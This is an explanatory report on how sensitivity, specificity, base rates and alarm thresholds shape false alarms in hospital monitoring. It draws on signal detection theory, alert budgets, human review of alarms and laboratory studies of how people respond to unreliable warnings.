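# Sensitivity and false alarms in AI-assisted medical monitoring, and how people and detectors share the work

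## Medical monitors, their alarms and their errors

Medical monitoring means repeatedly measuring a patient's vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, temperature and blood oxygen) so that staff can catch a dangerous change before it does harm. No hospital has enough nurses to watch every patient's readings constantly, so hospitals use detectors. A detector is any rule or model that turns patient data into a risk score or an alarm, which is a signal that someone should check the patient. Some detectors are simple rules, such as sounding an alarm if the heart rate drops below 50. Others are machine-learning models trained on large collections of hospital records.

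Any detector can fail to sound while a patient deteriorates, or sound when nothing is wrong. A setting that reduces missed deteriorations usually increases false alarms. Needless alarms waste staff time, and staff who hear many of them may begin to respond slowly or stop responding, a problem usually called alarm fatigue. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes the international standard for medical alarms, formally defines alarm fatigue as a situation in which frequent alarm signals desensitise the operator, who may then fail to perceive, recognise or act on one (IEC, 2020).

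### Where detectors work

The most familiar detector is the bedside monitor. A patient in intensive care typically has electrodes on the chest for the electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity), a clip on one finger that estimates the oxygen in the blood, and a cuff or an arterial line for blood pressure. Each measurement has an upper and a lower limit, and the monitor alarms when a reading crosses one. Bedside monitors are usually linked to other screens. In *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) describe a large German university hospital that has bedside monitors, further monitors that combine the data of two or three rooms, and a central station. Heart patients outside intensive care often have telemetry, which is continuous ECG monitoring from a distance. One technician or nurse may watch many telemetry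 patients across several units, and Shah and Senapati (2026) regard this as a weak point in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*.

Most patients on general wards have not been monitored continuously. Nurses measure their vital signs on a schedule, with gaps that can last several hours, especially overnight (Dong and Yang, *From perception to response*, 2026). Adhesive patches and wrist-worn monitors now fill some of those gaps.

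Early-warning models work from the patient's record and need no sensor of their own. They grew out of simple points systems such as the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score. In these systems, each abnormal vital sign adds points, and a high total requires staff to reassess the patient or call for help. A model uses more inputs and recalculates the risk every few minutes or every few hours, depending on the product. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) describes models that use vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. One of them uses six vital signs to predict sepsis, an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the organs, up to 48 hours before it begins. When the risk passes a threshold, the system sends a message, which hospitals usually call an alert.

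An alert that predicts a condition such as sepsis is harder to check than a bedside alarm. When a monitor shows a falling heart rate, a nurse can go to the patient and see fairly quickly whether the reading is right. After a sepsis alert, the nurse may find a patient who looks well, which is equally consistent with a false alert and a correct early one.

Some monitors are used at home, such as glucose sensors for people with diabetes, wristbands that detect convulsive seizures, and finger clips and blood-pressure cuffs that send readings to a hospital. The detectors can be much the same as on a ward, but the person who receives the alarm may be the patient, or a parent asleep in the next room.

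### One alarm from sensor to response

A man with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that can leave patients permanently short of oxygen, might lie on a ward with a clip on his finger. The clip shines red and infrared light through his fingertip, and the monitor uses the light that gets through to calculate his oxygen saturation, the percentage of his haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. If he scratches his nose or the clip slips, the light changes for reasons unrelated to his lungs, and the reading changes too. Engineers call such a disturbance an artefact.

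The monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's oxygen saturation falls below a set limit. Most hospitals keep the factory settings, according to Jacques and Williams (2016) in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, and those settings suit a healthy adult. If the lower limit is 90%, a patient whose usual saturation is 88% will set off the alarm while stable. Jacques and Williams suggest that a clinician might lower the limit for such a patient to 80%, if that is the level at which the clinician would intervene. Many hospitals require a doctor's order or the signatures of two nurses for this change.

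Now his saturation falls to 78%. Many monitors delay the alarm for some seconds so that a dip from a cough or a slipped clip can pass without setting it off. This also delays the alarm by the same few seconds when the fall is real. If the reading stays low, the system enters what the IEC calls an alarm condition, meaning it has determined that there is a potential or actual hazard that somebody needs to know about or respond to. According to the standard's notes, an alarm condition can be invalid, and the system can miss one.

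The standard divides alarm equipment by function. A source starts the alarm condition, an integrator directs it to the right place, and a communicator turns it into a sound, a light or a text. Each alarm has a priority, which the IEC ties to what staff should do with their current work. They should interrupt it for a high-priority alarm, re-plan it for a medium-priority one, and only plan for later for a low-priority one. According to Har-El's *A.1 General guidance*, a copy of the standard's explanatory annex, the signal should ideally also help the nurse identify the patient, the cause and the type of response needed. Real messages can be terser, such as "Heart rate lower limit violation", the example in *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems*.

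The nurse who receives the alarm can accept responsibility for it. On systems that allow a reply, the nurse can instead reject the alarm, which may pass it to a colleague. If the nurse does neither within a set time, the system registers that nobody is responding.

The trial protocol in *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* describes how nurses check alarms from surgical patients who wear a patch sensor. The nurse evaluates the alarm, goes to see the patient, or does both. If the alarm has an obvious, harmless cause, such as physiotherapy raising the heart rate, the nurse need do nothing more. If the readings have been abnormal for a long time and the nurse finds no complication, she may adjust the alarm settings. In all other cases she measures the vital signs by hand, calculates the MEWS and, if it is abnormal, follows the hospital's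 rules for calling help.

The response to an alarm is often a small action. In *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*, a caregiver recalled an alarm sounding as her child's oxygen saturation dropped to 89%. She called the nurse, and the staff could turn up the oxygen.

### Counting the errors

A patient is either in danger or not, and a detector either sounds or stays silent, which gives four possible outcomes. OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site for anaesthetists, takes these from signal detection theory. A hit is an alarm during real danger, and a miss is silence during real danger. A false alarm is one that sounds when the event it names is absent. The fourth outcome is correct silence, which a good detector produces nearly all the time.

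Suppose a hospital examines 1,000 hours of monitoring, and suppose the patient was in danger during 50 of them. The counts are invented.

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 (hits) | 95 (false alarms) | 140 |
| Silence | 5 (misses) | 855 (correct silences) | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true events that the detector flags (in this example, 45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-events for which it raises no alarm (855 of 950, also 90%). The base rate is the share of examined hours in which the event occurs (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true (45 of 140, or about 32%).

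Sensitivity and specificity describe a detector from its designer's point of view, but the nurse who answers its alarms experiences its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and safe hours outnumber dangerous ones by nineteen to one, about two of every three alarms she answers are false.

Another weakness of specificity in continuous monitoring is that it depends on what is counted as one non-event. Dividing the same 1,000 hours into ten-minute windows gives 6,000 windows. If each alarm and each event still fills a single window, there are 95 false alarms in 5,950 safe windows, and specificity rises from 90% to about 98% even though the ward hears just as many alarms. So it helps to ask for the alarm burden as well, which is the number of alarms per patient, per nurse or per day.

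### False, technical and non-actionable alarms

A loose electrode can set off two different alarms. If the contact breaks, the monitor displays "leads off", which is a technical alarm that correctly reports a problem with the equipment. If the contact is only intermittent, the ECG trace turns jagged and the software may raise a false alarm by classifying it as a dangerous heart rhythm while the heart beats normally. Jacques and Williams trace both alarms to artefact, and clean skin and fresh electrodes help prevent both. Ordinary care also produces artefacts. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* mentions suctioning a breathing tube, cleaning the mouth and turning the patient over.

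A non-actionable alarm may be technically correct but requires no change in care. For example, a sleeping patient's oxygen level may drop below the limit for half a minute and recover before anyone reaches the bed. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* uses brief low-oxygen alarms as an example.

Whether an alarm counts as actionable depends on the definition. Under the IEC standard, an alarm is actionable if a panel of experts would agree that somebody must act to prevent harm within the time implied by the alarm's priority. Looking at the patient can count as acting, and so can correcting a badly chosen alarm limit. Klopfenstein and colleagues wanted a rule that a computer could apply to millions of stored alarms, so they count only treatments that counteract a decline, such as more breathing support or a change of drug dose. If an alarm rightly brings a nurse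 to the bed, and she checks the patient and leaves without changing the treatment, the alarm can be actionable under the IEC definition but not under theirs. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore report very different shares of actionable alarms from identical logs.

Writers also use "false" inconsistently. OpenAnesthesia counts alarms from overly cautious thresholds as false, although the measurement behind them may be accurate, and other authors would call those alarms non-actionable. "Nuisance alarm" is even less consistent, since some writers use it only for true but unhelpful alarms and the IEC allows it to include false ones too.

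Whether a brief oxygen dip counts as a hit or a false alarm in the table above depends on the event the detector is supposed to find. The dip is a hit if the event is "saturation below 90%" but a false alarm if the event is "patient needs treatment". If 30 of the 45 hits were dips of this sort, the PPV for patients who need treatment would be 15 of 140, or about 11%, with the same detector and the same alarms. A PPV means little unless the reader knows what was counted as a true alarm, and the alarm log alone does not show this. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* points out that such logs do not record whether an alarm was true or whether treatment followed.

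### How people and detectors divide the work

"Teaming" here means a simple division of labour in which the detector monitors the patient continuously and a person interprets what it flags and acts. Dong and Yang borrow terms from the nervous system for the two parts. The afferent limb runs from the sensor to the notification, and the efferent limb is the response. Sensitivity and PPV measure only the afferent limb, so even a detector with perfect sensitivity doesn't help a patient if nobody responds.

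Hospitals connect the halves in several ways, and four arrangements cover most of them:

- The alarm goes directly to the bedside, or to the phone of the nurse responsible, who decides alone.
- A remote reviewer screens alarms from many patients and passes on those that seem to matter.
- A silent display shows trends or risk scores, and staff look at it when they choose.
- An automatic call summons a response team once a reading or score passes a threshold.

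Real systems mix these arrangements. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes a hospital group where a technician at a central dashboard first reviews each alarm from a wearable sensor, then dismisses it or sends it to a nurse in a virtual intensive care unit. That nurse contacts the bedside nurse or calls out the emergency team. *The organization of virtual care centers* describes variants used for remote monitoring in the Netherlands. At some centres, each hospital's nurses handle incoming messages themselves and consult the patient's specialist when needed. At others, a front office first filters out non-medical problems, such as a patient who cannot install the app.

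## What theory says about where to set the threshold

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a detector distinguishes dangerous readings from harmless ones and where its threshold is set. A hospital can help the detector distinguish them by giving it better sensors or software, but moving the threshold only trades missed dangers for false alarms, or the reverse. Engineers developed the theory around the mid-twentieth century for radar and other electronic signals, and psychologists and medical researchers later adopted it.

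### Two overlapping distributions

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory using eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In the paper's invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 can come from either, so no cut-off sorts every eye correctly. A doctor who lowers the cut-off from 30 to 25 will find more diseased eyes but will also send more healthy people for unnecessary treatment.

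In their breast cancer example, a radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly suspect 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she lowers that threshold to 2%, she might find 95 of the cancers and wrongly suspect 50 of the healthy women, even though her skill at reading the images hasn't changed.

Suppose a monitor's detector scores each time window of patient data, with higher scores suggesting danger. The scores of the safe windows form one bell curve, and the scores of the dangerous windows form another that sits further to the right and overlaps the first. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is called d' ("d prime"). A d' of zero means the score carries no information, and a larger d' means less overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, which the calculations below use, both curves are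 normal distributions with the same spread.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 time windows, 10 of which contain a dangerous event. The hospital starts with a threshold that gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 each. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. The threshold is therefore 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the safe curve and, by the same reasoning, 1.28 below the centre of the danger curve. Adding the two distances gives a d' of 2.56.

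Now the hospital raises the threshold until only 1% of safe windows exceed it. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the safe curve and just under a quarter of a standard deviation below the centre of the danger curve, so only 59% of the dangerous windows still score above it. The table compares the two settings. Fractions of an event are averages over many such sets of windows.

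| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| True alarms | 9 | 5.9 |
| Missed events | 1 | 4.1 |
| False alarms | 99 | 9.9 |
| PPV | 8% | 37% |
| Alarms checked per true event | 12 | 2.7 |

A d' of 2.56 is rather generous. Scurich, John and Burns list published values for a range of tests in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*. Most fall between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare. The blood test for prostate cancer has a d' of 2.0, and forecasts of rain in Chicago have a d' of 1.5. If the imaginary detector had a d' of 2.0, its sensitivity would be 0.76 at a specificity of 0.90 and only 0.37 at a specificity of 0.99.

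### Why most alarms for rare events are false

PPV follows from sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. The chance that a window contains an event and sets off the alarm is the base rate times the sensitivity, here 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. The chance that a window is safe and still sets off the alarm is 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099. Together these give the PPV:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

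This gives 0.009 / 0.108, or 8%. The formula follows from Bayes's theorem, and Botzer, Meyer and colleagues set it out in this form for alarms in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*. In the earlier table, the same sensitivity and specificity gave a PPV of 32% because danger was present in 5% of the hours instead of 1%.

The ratio of true to false alarms equals the odds of an event before any alarm (1 to 99) multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). At the sensitive setting this multiplier is 9, which gives 1 true alarm for every 11 false ones. For half the alarms to be true, the multiplier would have to be 99. A detector that finds 90% of events would then need a specificity of about 99.1%, which is hard to achieve with a sensor clipped to a moving patient.

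Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, works through the same problem for airport cargo. An imaginary scanner examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It sounds an alarm for 90 of the dangerous items and 500 of the harmless ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. Cazares points out that a buyer can often predict this, because past records give an estimate of the base rate before the detector exists.

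The phrase "false alarm rate" has two meanings. In signal detection theory it means the share of safe windows that set off an alarm, which is 10% at the sensitive setting. On a ward, people often use it for the share of alarms that are false, which is 92% at that setting.

An average PPV also overstates how often the weakest alarms are real. When the hospital moves from the strict setting to the sensitive one, it gains about 3 true alarms and 89 false ones, so only about 3% of the *extra* alarms are real. If the monitor makes the same sound for every alarm, the nurse cannot tell these weak alarms from the strong ones that the strict setting would also have raised.

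### The threshold that costs least

Whether 3 more true alarms are worth 89 more false ones depends on how bad each error is. The theory turns this judgement into a rule using the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the danger curve at a given score divided by the height of the safe curve at that score. A likelihood ratio of 5 means a dangerous window is five times as likely as a safe one to produce that score.

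Take one window with a known score. If the detector sounds, the expected cost is the probability that the patient is safe times the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, the expected cost is the probability of danger times the cost of a miss. Sounding is cheaper when the odds of danger exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so with p for the base rate the detector should sound when

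likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is than correct silence, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is than a hit.

*The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, from the US National Academies, derives the same rule by finding the cut-off that minimizes the total expected harm from both errors. In its example, missing a slow-growing cancer shortens life by half a year, and a false positive shortens it by a twentieth of a year because the follow-up surgery is risky. If 10% of the people screened have the cancer, the best cut-off has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83%. If only 1% have it, the best cut-off has a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 99%. Each error is equally harmful in both groups, but the second group has 99 healthy people for every person with cancer, compared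 with nine in the first, so a loose cut-off would do more harm through false positives.

In the monitoring example, the base-rate term is 99. At the sensitive threshold, the two curves are equally high, so the likelihood ratio is 1. That setting is optimal only if one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. At the strict threshold, the likelihood ratio is about 14.6, which is optimal if a miss is as bad as about 7 false alarms. A hospital that leaves the detector at either setting is acting as if it had made the corresponding judgment about how bad a miss is, even if nobody there has discussed it.

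*Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) cites economic estimates suggesting that a missed deterioration may cost roughly 20 to 40 times as much as a false alarm. If it costs 30 times as much, the best threshold lies between the sensitive and strict settings, with a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.96. This threshold produces about 8 true and 40 false alarms per 1,000 windows. Its total cost, including misses, equals that of 102 false alarms, compared with 129 for the sensitive setting and 132 for the strict one.

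The ratio is still a value judgement, as Scurich and colleagues say of the trade-off between the two errors in airport security. People are also not very good at turning such a judgement into a threshold. In two experiments by Botzer and colleagues, participants who knew the fault rate and the payoffs set the threshold of a device that marked factory products as faulty or intact. Their settings missed the optimum whatever else the researchers told them, but came closest when they could see how often a red signal meant a fault and a green one meant an intact product (the predictive values). In earlier experiments, people tended to choose thresholds that were too moderate, either less strict or less lenient than the payoffs warranted. The participants in the first of the two experiments were engineering students, so the results are only indirect evidence about nurses. They suggest that a hospital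 asking staff to adjust alarm limits should show them the likely PPV as well as the sensitivity.

### When staff do not answer every alarm

The cost rule counts an event as caught once the detector sounds, even if nobody responds. A more useful measure is effective sensitivity, the share of true events that the detector flags and a person acts on. If staff respond to true and false alarms at the same rate, effective sensitivity is the detector's sensitivity times that response rate.

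Suppose staff answer 95% of alarms at the strict setting. They act on 0.95 × 5.94 = 5.64 of the 10 events. At the sensitive setting the detector flags 9 events, so staff must answer 5.64 / 9, or about 63%, of its alarms to act on as many. Below that response rate, the sensitive setting protects fewer patients.

Even at the break-even point, the sensitive setting is worse, because staff would answer about 68 alarms per 1,000 windows to catch as many events as they could have caught by answering 15.

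The break-even response rate varies with the detector. With a d' of 2.0 and the same two specificities, it is 46% rather than 63%, because a weaker detector loses a larger share of its true alarms when the hospital tightens the threshold. In general, lowering the threshold helps only while sensitivity rises by a larger proportion than the response rate falls.

The calculation also assumes that nurses ignore alarms at random. A nurse who can see from the doorway that a patient is fine, or who knows that he always pulls at his finger clip, will skip mostly false alarms, so effective sensitivity will be higher than the simple product. Delay has the opposite effect, because the calculation counts an alarm as answered even if the nurse responds after twenty minutes, when the patient may have lost most of the benefit.

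According to Botzer and colleagues, it makes sense to answer an alarm when the odds that it is true exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. At the sensitive setting the odds are 1 to 11, so a nurse should answer if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a wasted check. If a miss is 20 to 40 times as bad, she should answer every alarm, even though 92% of them are false.

That conclusion depends on the burden of a wasted check staying the same all day, but the burden varies with workload. Checking one alarm on a quiet shift takes a short walk, while checking the fiftieth may mean leaving a patient halfway through a procedure. At some point the harm to that patient exceeds the expected benefit of the check. People also stop believing a source that is usually wrong, and how steeply their response rate falls as PPV falls has to be measured in experiments.

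Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, observe of alerts in general that designers usually set thresholds low because they consider misses worse than false alarms. They add that designers do not always realise that a high false alarm rate can lead the operator to ignore the alert altogether. In this report's terms, such designers maximise sensitivity when they should maximise effective sensitivity.

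### Alert budgets

If the response rate depends on workload, a hospital can first decide how many alarms its staff can answer and then set the threshold to match. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) propose such an alert budget for intensive care and want the clinical team to agree on it before anyone trains the model.

Martin-Loeches and Cai give the example of a 20-bed unit where a model scores every patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, the staff receive 6 alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a PPV of 20%, roughly 5 of the 6 need no action. If the team will accept at most 2 alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be actionable, no more than 1.7% of scores may trigger an alert, and the PPV must be at least 33%. They stress that these numbers are not recommendations, since an acceptable burden depends on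 staffing, how urgent the event is and whether the alert interrupts people.

The imaginary detector fits this budget at its strict setting, where 1.6% of windows trigger an alarm and the PPV is 37%, but it misses four events in ten. At the sensitive setting, nearly 11% of windows trigger an alarm, which would mean 13 alerts a day on such a unit. A budget makes the workload bearable, but it can do so by leaving patients undetected, so a team should check the resulting sensitivity before agreeing to one.

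When the number of alerts is limited, the goal is to build a model with the highest sensitivity at that number. Developers more often compare models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of safe windows that set off an alarm, for every possible threshold. The area therefore also reflects performance at thresholds that would produce far more alarms than any ward could answer.

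Ratigan and colleagues offer a measure, the partial VOROS (short for "volume over the ROC surface"), that excludes those thresholds. Stakeholders set a minimum PPV and a maximum number of alarms, and each limit is a straight line on the ROC plot. With 10 events in 1,000 windows, a minimum PPV of one third means sensitivity must be at least 49.5 times the share of safe windows that trigger an alarm. The maximum counts both true and false alarms, so with a limit of 17, a detector that found all 10 events could raise only 7 false alarms. The region that satisfies both limits is a small polygon near the left edge of the plot.

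For a given cost ratio, the measure takes the detector's lowest-cost allowed threshold and calculates what share of this region would have a higher cost. It then averages this share over the cost ratios that the stakeholders consider plausible. A useful detector scores closer to 1, and one that never sounds an alarm scores 0.

The limits can change which detector looks best. Ratigan and colleagues re-analysed ROC curves from 362,926 patient stays in seven Connecticut hospitals, where the event was death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The original study had concluded that the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) outperformed both its successor, NEWS2, and the Rothman Index, a commercial risk score. Measured by partial VOROS, NEWS was best only when staff could handle alarms on more than about 5% of cases. With less capacity, NEWS2 was better if staff demanded a high PPV, and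 the Rothman Index was better if they would accept a lower one.

Getting these limits from clinicians is harder than applying them. Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey in which South Korean critical care physicians wanted a median PPV of at least 28.5%, but they acknowledge that people without technical training may struggle to state such limits. A threshold that meets the limits on one set of patients can also fail to meet them on the next. In one test by Ratigan and colleagues, models chosen for a PPV of at least 50% had a PPV of about 44% on new patients from the same database, purely because of chance variation, so they suggest building in a margin.

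A fixed limit also describes people's behavior crudely. It implies that staff answer every alarm up to the limit, when their response probably declines gradually as alarms increase. It also counts alarms over a whole period, so two alerts a day stay within the budget even if both arrive during the same emergency.

### Adding a human check

So far we have assumed that the person either answers an alarm or ignores it. In practice, the nurse or technician who answers also judges whether the alarm is real, and can filter out many of the false alarms that a sensitive threshold creates.

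Suppose a reviewer checks every alarm at the sensitive setting, confirming 95% of the true ones and dismissing 80% of the false ones. That leaves 8.55 of the 9 true alarms and 19.8 of the 99 false alarms. The combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the PPV rises from 8% to 30%. If the hospital instead raised the detector's threshold until about 20 false alarms remained, it would catch only about 7 of the 10 events.

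The reviewer does well partly because the detector has already removed most of the safe windows. Events make up 1% of all windows but 8% of the ones the reviewer sees. Cazares shows the same effect with two machines in a row. The cargo scanner's 590 alarms go to a more expensive scanner, which flags 88 of the 90 real threats and 20 of the 500 harmless items, raising PPV from 15% to 81%.

These gains depend on the reviewer having enough time. If each window lasts an hour, a 20-bed unit produces 1,000 windows in about two days, and the reviewer must check 108 alarms in that time. At five minutes each, this takes nine hours. The same break-even applies as before, so if she checks fewer than about 63% of the alarms, the pair finds fewer events than it would with the strict setting and a 95% response rate.

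They also depend on the reviewer and the detector making independent errors. Multiplying 0.10 by 0.20 gives the share of safe windows that both get wrong only if the windows that set off false alarms are no harder for the reviewer to judge than other safe windows. A reviewer with a specificity of 0.80 would wrongly see danger in 198 of the 990 safe windows if she judged them all. If those 198 included all 99 of the detector's false alarms, she would confirm every one and the PPV would stay near 8%. This could happen if she looked at the same corrupted trace that caused the detector's errors. If she went to the bed and felt for a pulse, her errors would have much less in common with the detector's. How often the errors are independent in practice has to be measured.

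The number of missed events depends much less on this assumption. The reviewer would overlook only one event in twenty on average, so the combined sensitivity stays between 0.85 and 0.90 however much the errors overlap.

A well-calibrated reviewer should also demand different amounts of evidence depending on whether the detector has raised an alarm. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, gives formulas for a person who does this perfectly. After an alarm at the sensitive setting, the odds against danger are 11 to 1. If a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms, the reviewer should act on any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 11/30, or 0.37, which includes evidence that slightly favours safety. While the detector is silent, the odds against danger are 891 to 1, and the reviewer should act only on evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 30.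 The reviewer in the example, who confirms 95% of true alarms and 20% of false ones, applies almost exactly the right standard to alarms when a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this kind of partnership for factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They modelled the person and the alarm as two detectors with noisy, partly correlated information about the same process. Designers usually set the threshold where the alarm performs best on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not best for the pair, whose performance depends heavily on how the person divides attention between the alarm and everything else.

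The example shows why the best threshold could move either way. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but cannot review an event the detector never flagged, which is a reason to make the detector more sensitive than it would be if it worked alone. But each extra alarm takes up some of her time, which is a reason to make it less sensitive. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by setting the alarm according to the operator's workload.

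They also found, according to Wickens and Colcombe, that the pair may outperform the person working alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low. In the example, if the reviewer could inspect all 1,000 windows herself with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, her d' would be 2.49. If she checks every alarm instead, she and the detector reach the equivalent of 3.1. If false alarms wear her down until she checks only half the alarms, and she trusts the detector whenever it is silent, the pair's figure falls to 2.1. The pair does better than she would alone only if she checks more than about 72% of the alarms. This comparison favours the person working alone, because no nurse can inspect every window with equal care, but it shows that a good reviewer can do worse with a good detector than without one.

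## Laboratory experiments on how people answer unreliable alarms

People who have heard many false alarms tend to answer the next one slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. In his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz examined how the effect depends on the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and what people do to protect themselves. He also studied attempts to restore a warning's credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms.

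The best alarm threshold for a hospital depends on how steeply the response rate drops as PPV drops. Experimenters can measure this in a laboratory, where they decide which alarms are false.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, gave participants a tracking task and a detector that warned of a dangerous condition. Bonuses and penalties encouraged accurate tracking and quick answers to the warnings. At high PPVs people answered quickly. At middling to low PPVs their response times split into a fast cluster and a slow one. Most answers were still quick at a PPV of 39%, but most were slow at 25%, the lowest level in the experiment.

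Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs. A participant who earns money by tracking accurately loses some of it by looking away to answer a warning that is probably false. So a slow answer doesn't necessarily mean that someone is tired or careless, and telling people to try harder may achieve little while the PPV and the competing work stay the same.

### Answering as often as the alarms are true

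Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested alarms with PPVs of 25%, 50% and 75%. About 90% of participants answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered either every alarm or none.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms does worse than a fixed rule if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true and someone answers a random quarter of them. She is right when she answers a true alarm or skips a false one, which happens 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). If she ignored every alarm, she would be right 75% of the time.

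It does much worse when a miss is costly. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the average cost per alarm, counted in false alarms, is:

- 0.75 if she answers every alarm
- 7.5 if she answers none (0.25 × 30)
- 5.8 if she matches (0.25 × 0.75 for wasted answers, plus 0.75 × 0.25 × 30 for misses)

The expected loss changes linearly with the share of alarms she answers, so it is lowest when she answers all of them or none, unless both policies give the same loss. In this case, matching leads to nearly eight times the expected loss of answering every alarm. If the detector flags 90% of events, matching also cuts effective sensitivity to 22.5%.

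The habit isn't specific to alarms. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe a general human tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward. They say earlier research suggests this tendency is an instinctive response that people can override.

A group's average response rate can also look like matching when few individuals match. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) reported four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant control room. A detector inspected about six containers a minute and showed a red light for a suspected fault and a green one otherwise. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing sums to order chemicals. A correct decision earned two points, and a miss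 or a false alarm lost two.

The detector flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones, which is a d' of 1.09. The experimenters varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, which moved the PPV from 10% to 90%. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback, then saw a table of the detector's true error rates.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check the alarms. By the second block of 100 containers, they answered about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 10% and nearly all of them when it was 70% or 90%. At a PPV of 50% or less, the average response rate roughly followed the PPV. But of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 3 answered practically all of them and 16 fell in between. The students in between mostly answered alarms at a rate above the PPV (66% of alarms at a PPV of 50%, for example).

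These results suggest roughly what could happen on a ward where nurses had only the alarm to guide them. The imaginary detector described earlier had a PPV of 8% at its sensitive setting and 37% at its strict one. If nurses answered 16% of alarms at the sensitive setting, they would act on 1.4 of every 10 events. If they answered 37% at the strict setting, they would act on 2.2 of every 10. The strict setting would protect more patients, but both results would be terrible.

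Ignoring most alarms was a good way to earn points in this experiment, because both errors carried the same penalty and students who ignored alarms had more time for their sums. Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring alarms would not be good for safety. They recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm when misses are far worse than false alarms and nobody can check whether an alarm is real. Airline pilots already follow such a rule for collision warnings. A ward could adopt it too, but only if it had enough staff to answer every alarm when nine in ten are false.

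### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

A nurse has to decide how far to trust a silent monitor as well as a sounding one. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separates these two kinds of trust using the example of a cockpit light that warns of carburettor ice. A pilot shows compliance by acting as if there is ice when the light comes on, and reliance by taking no precautions while it is off. Meyer had already suggested the distinction after an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which participants partly adjusted to the warnings' validity but kept responding to invalid ones to the end.

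The PPV is the probability of danger when an alarm sounds, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability of safety when the detector is silent. The prediction is that a person who tracked both would comply less after false alarms and rely less after misses, but false alarms would not affect reliance and misses would not affect compliance. At the sensitive setting of the imaginary detector, only 8% of alarms are true but 99.9% of silences are correct, so a nurse has good reason to doubt an alarm and almost no reason to keep checking a quiet monitor.

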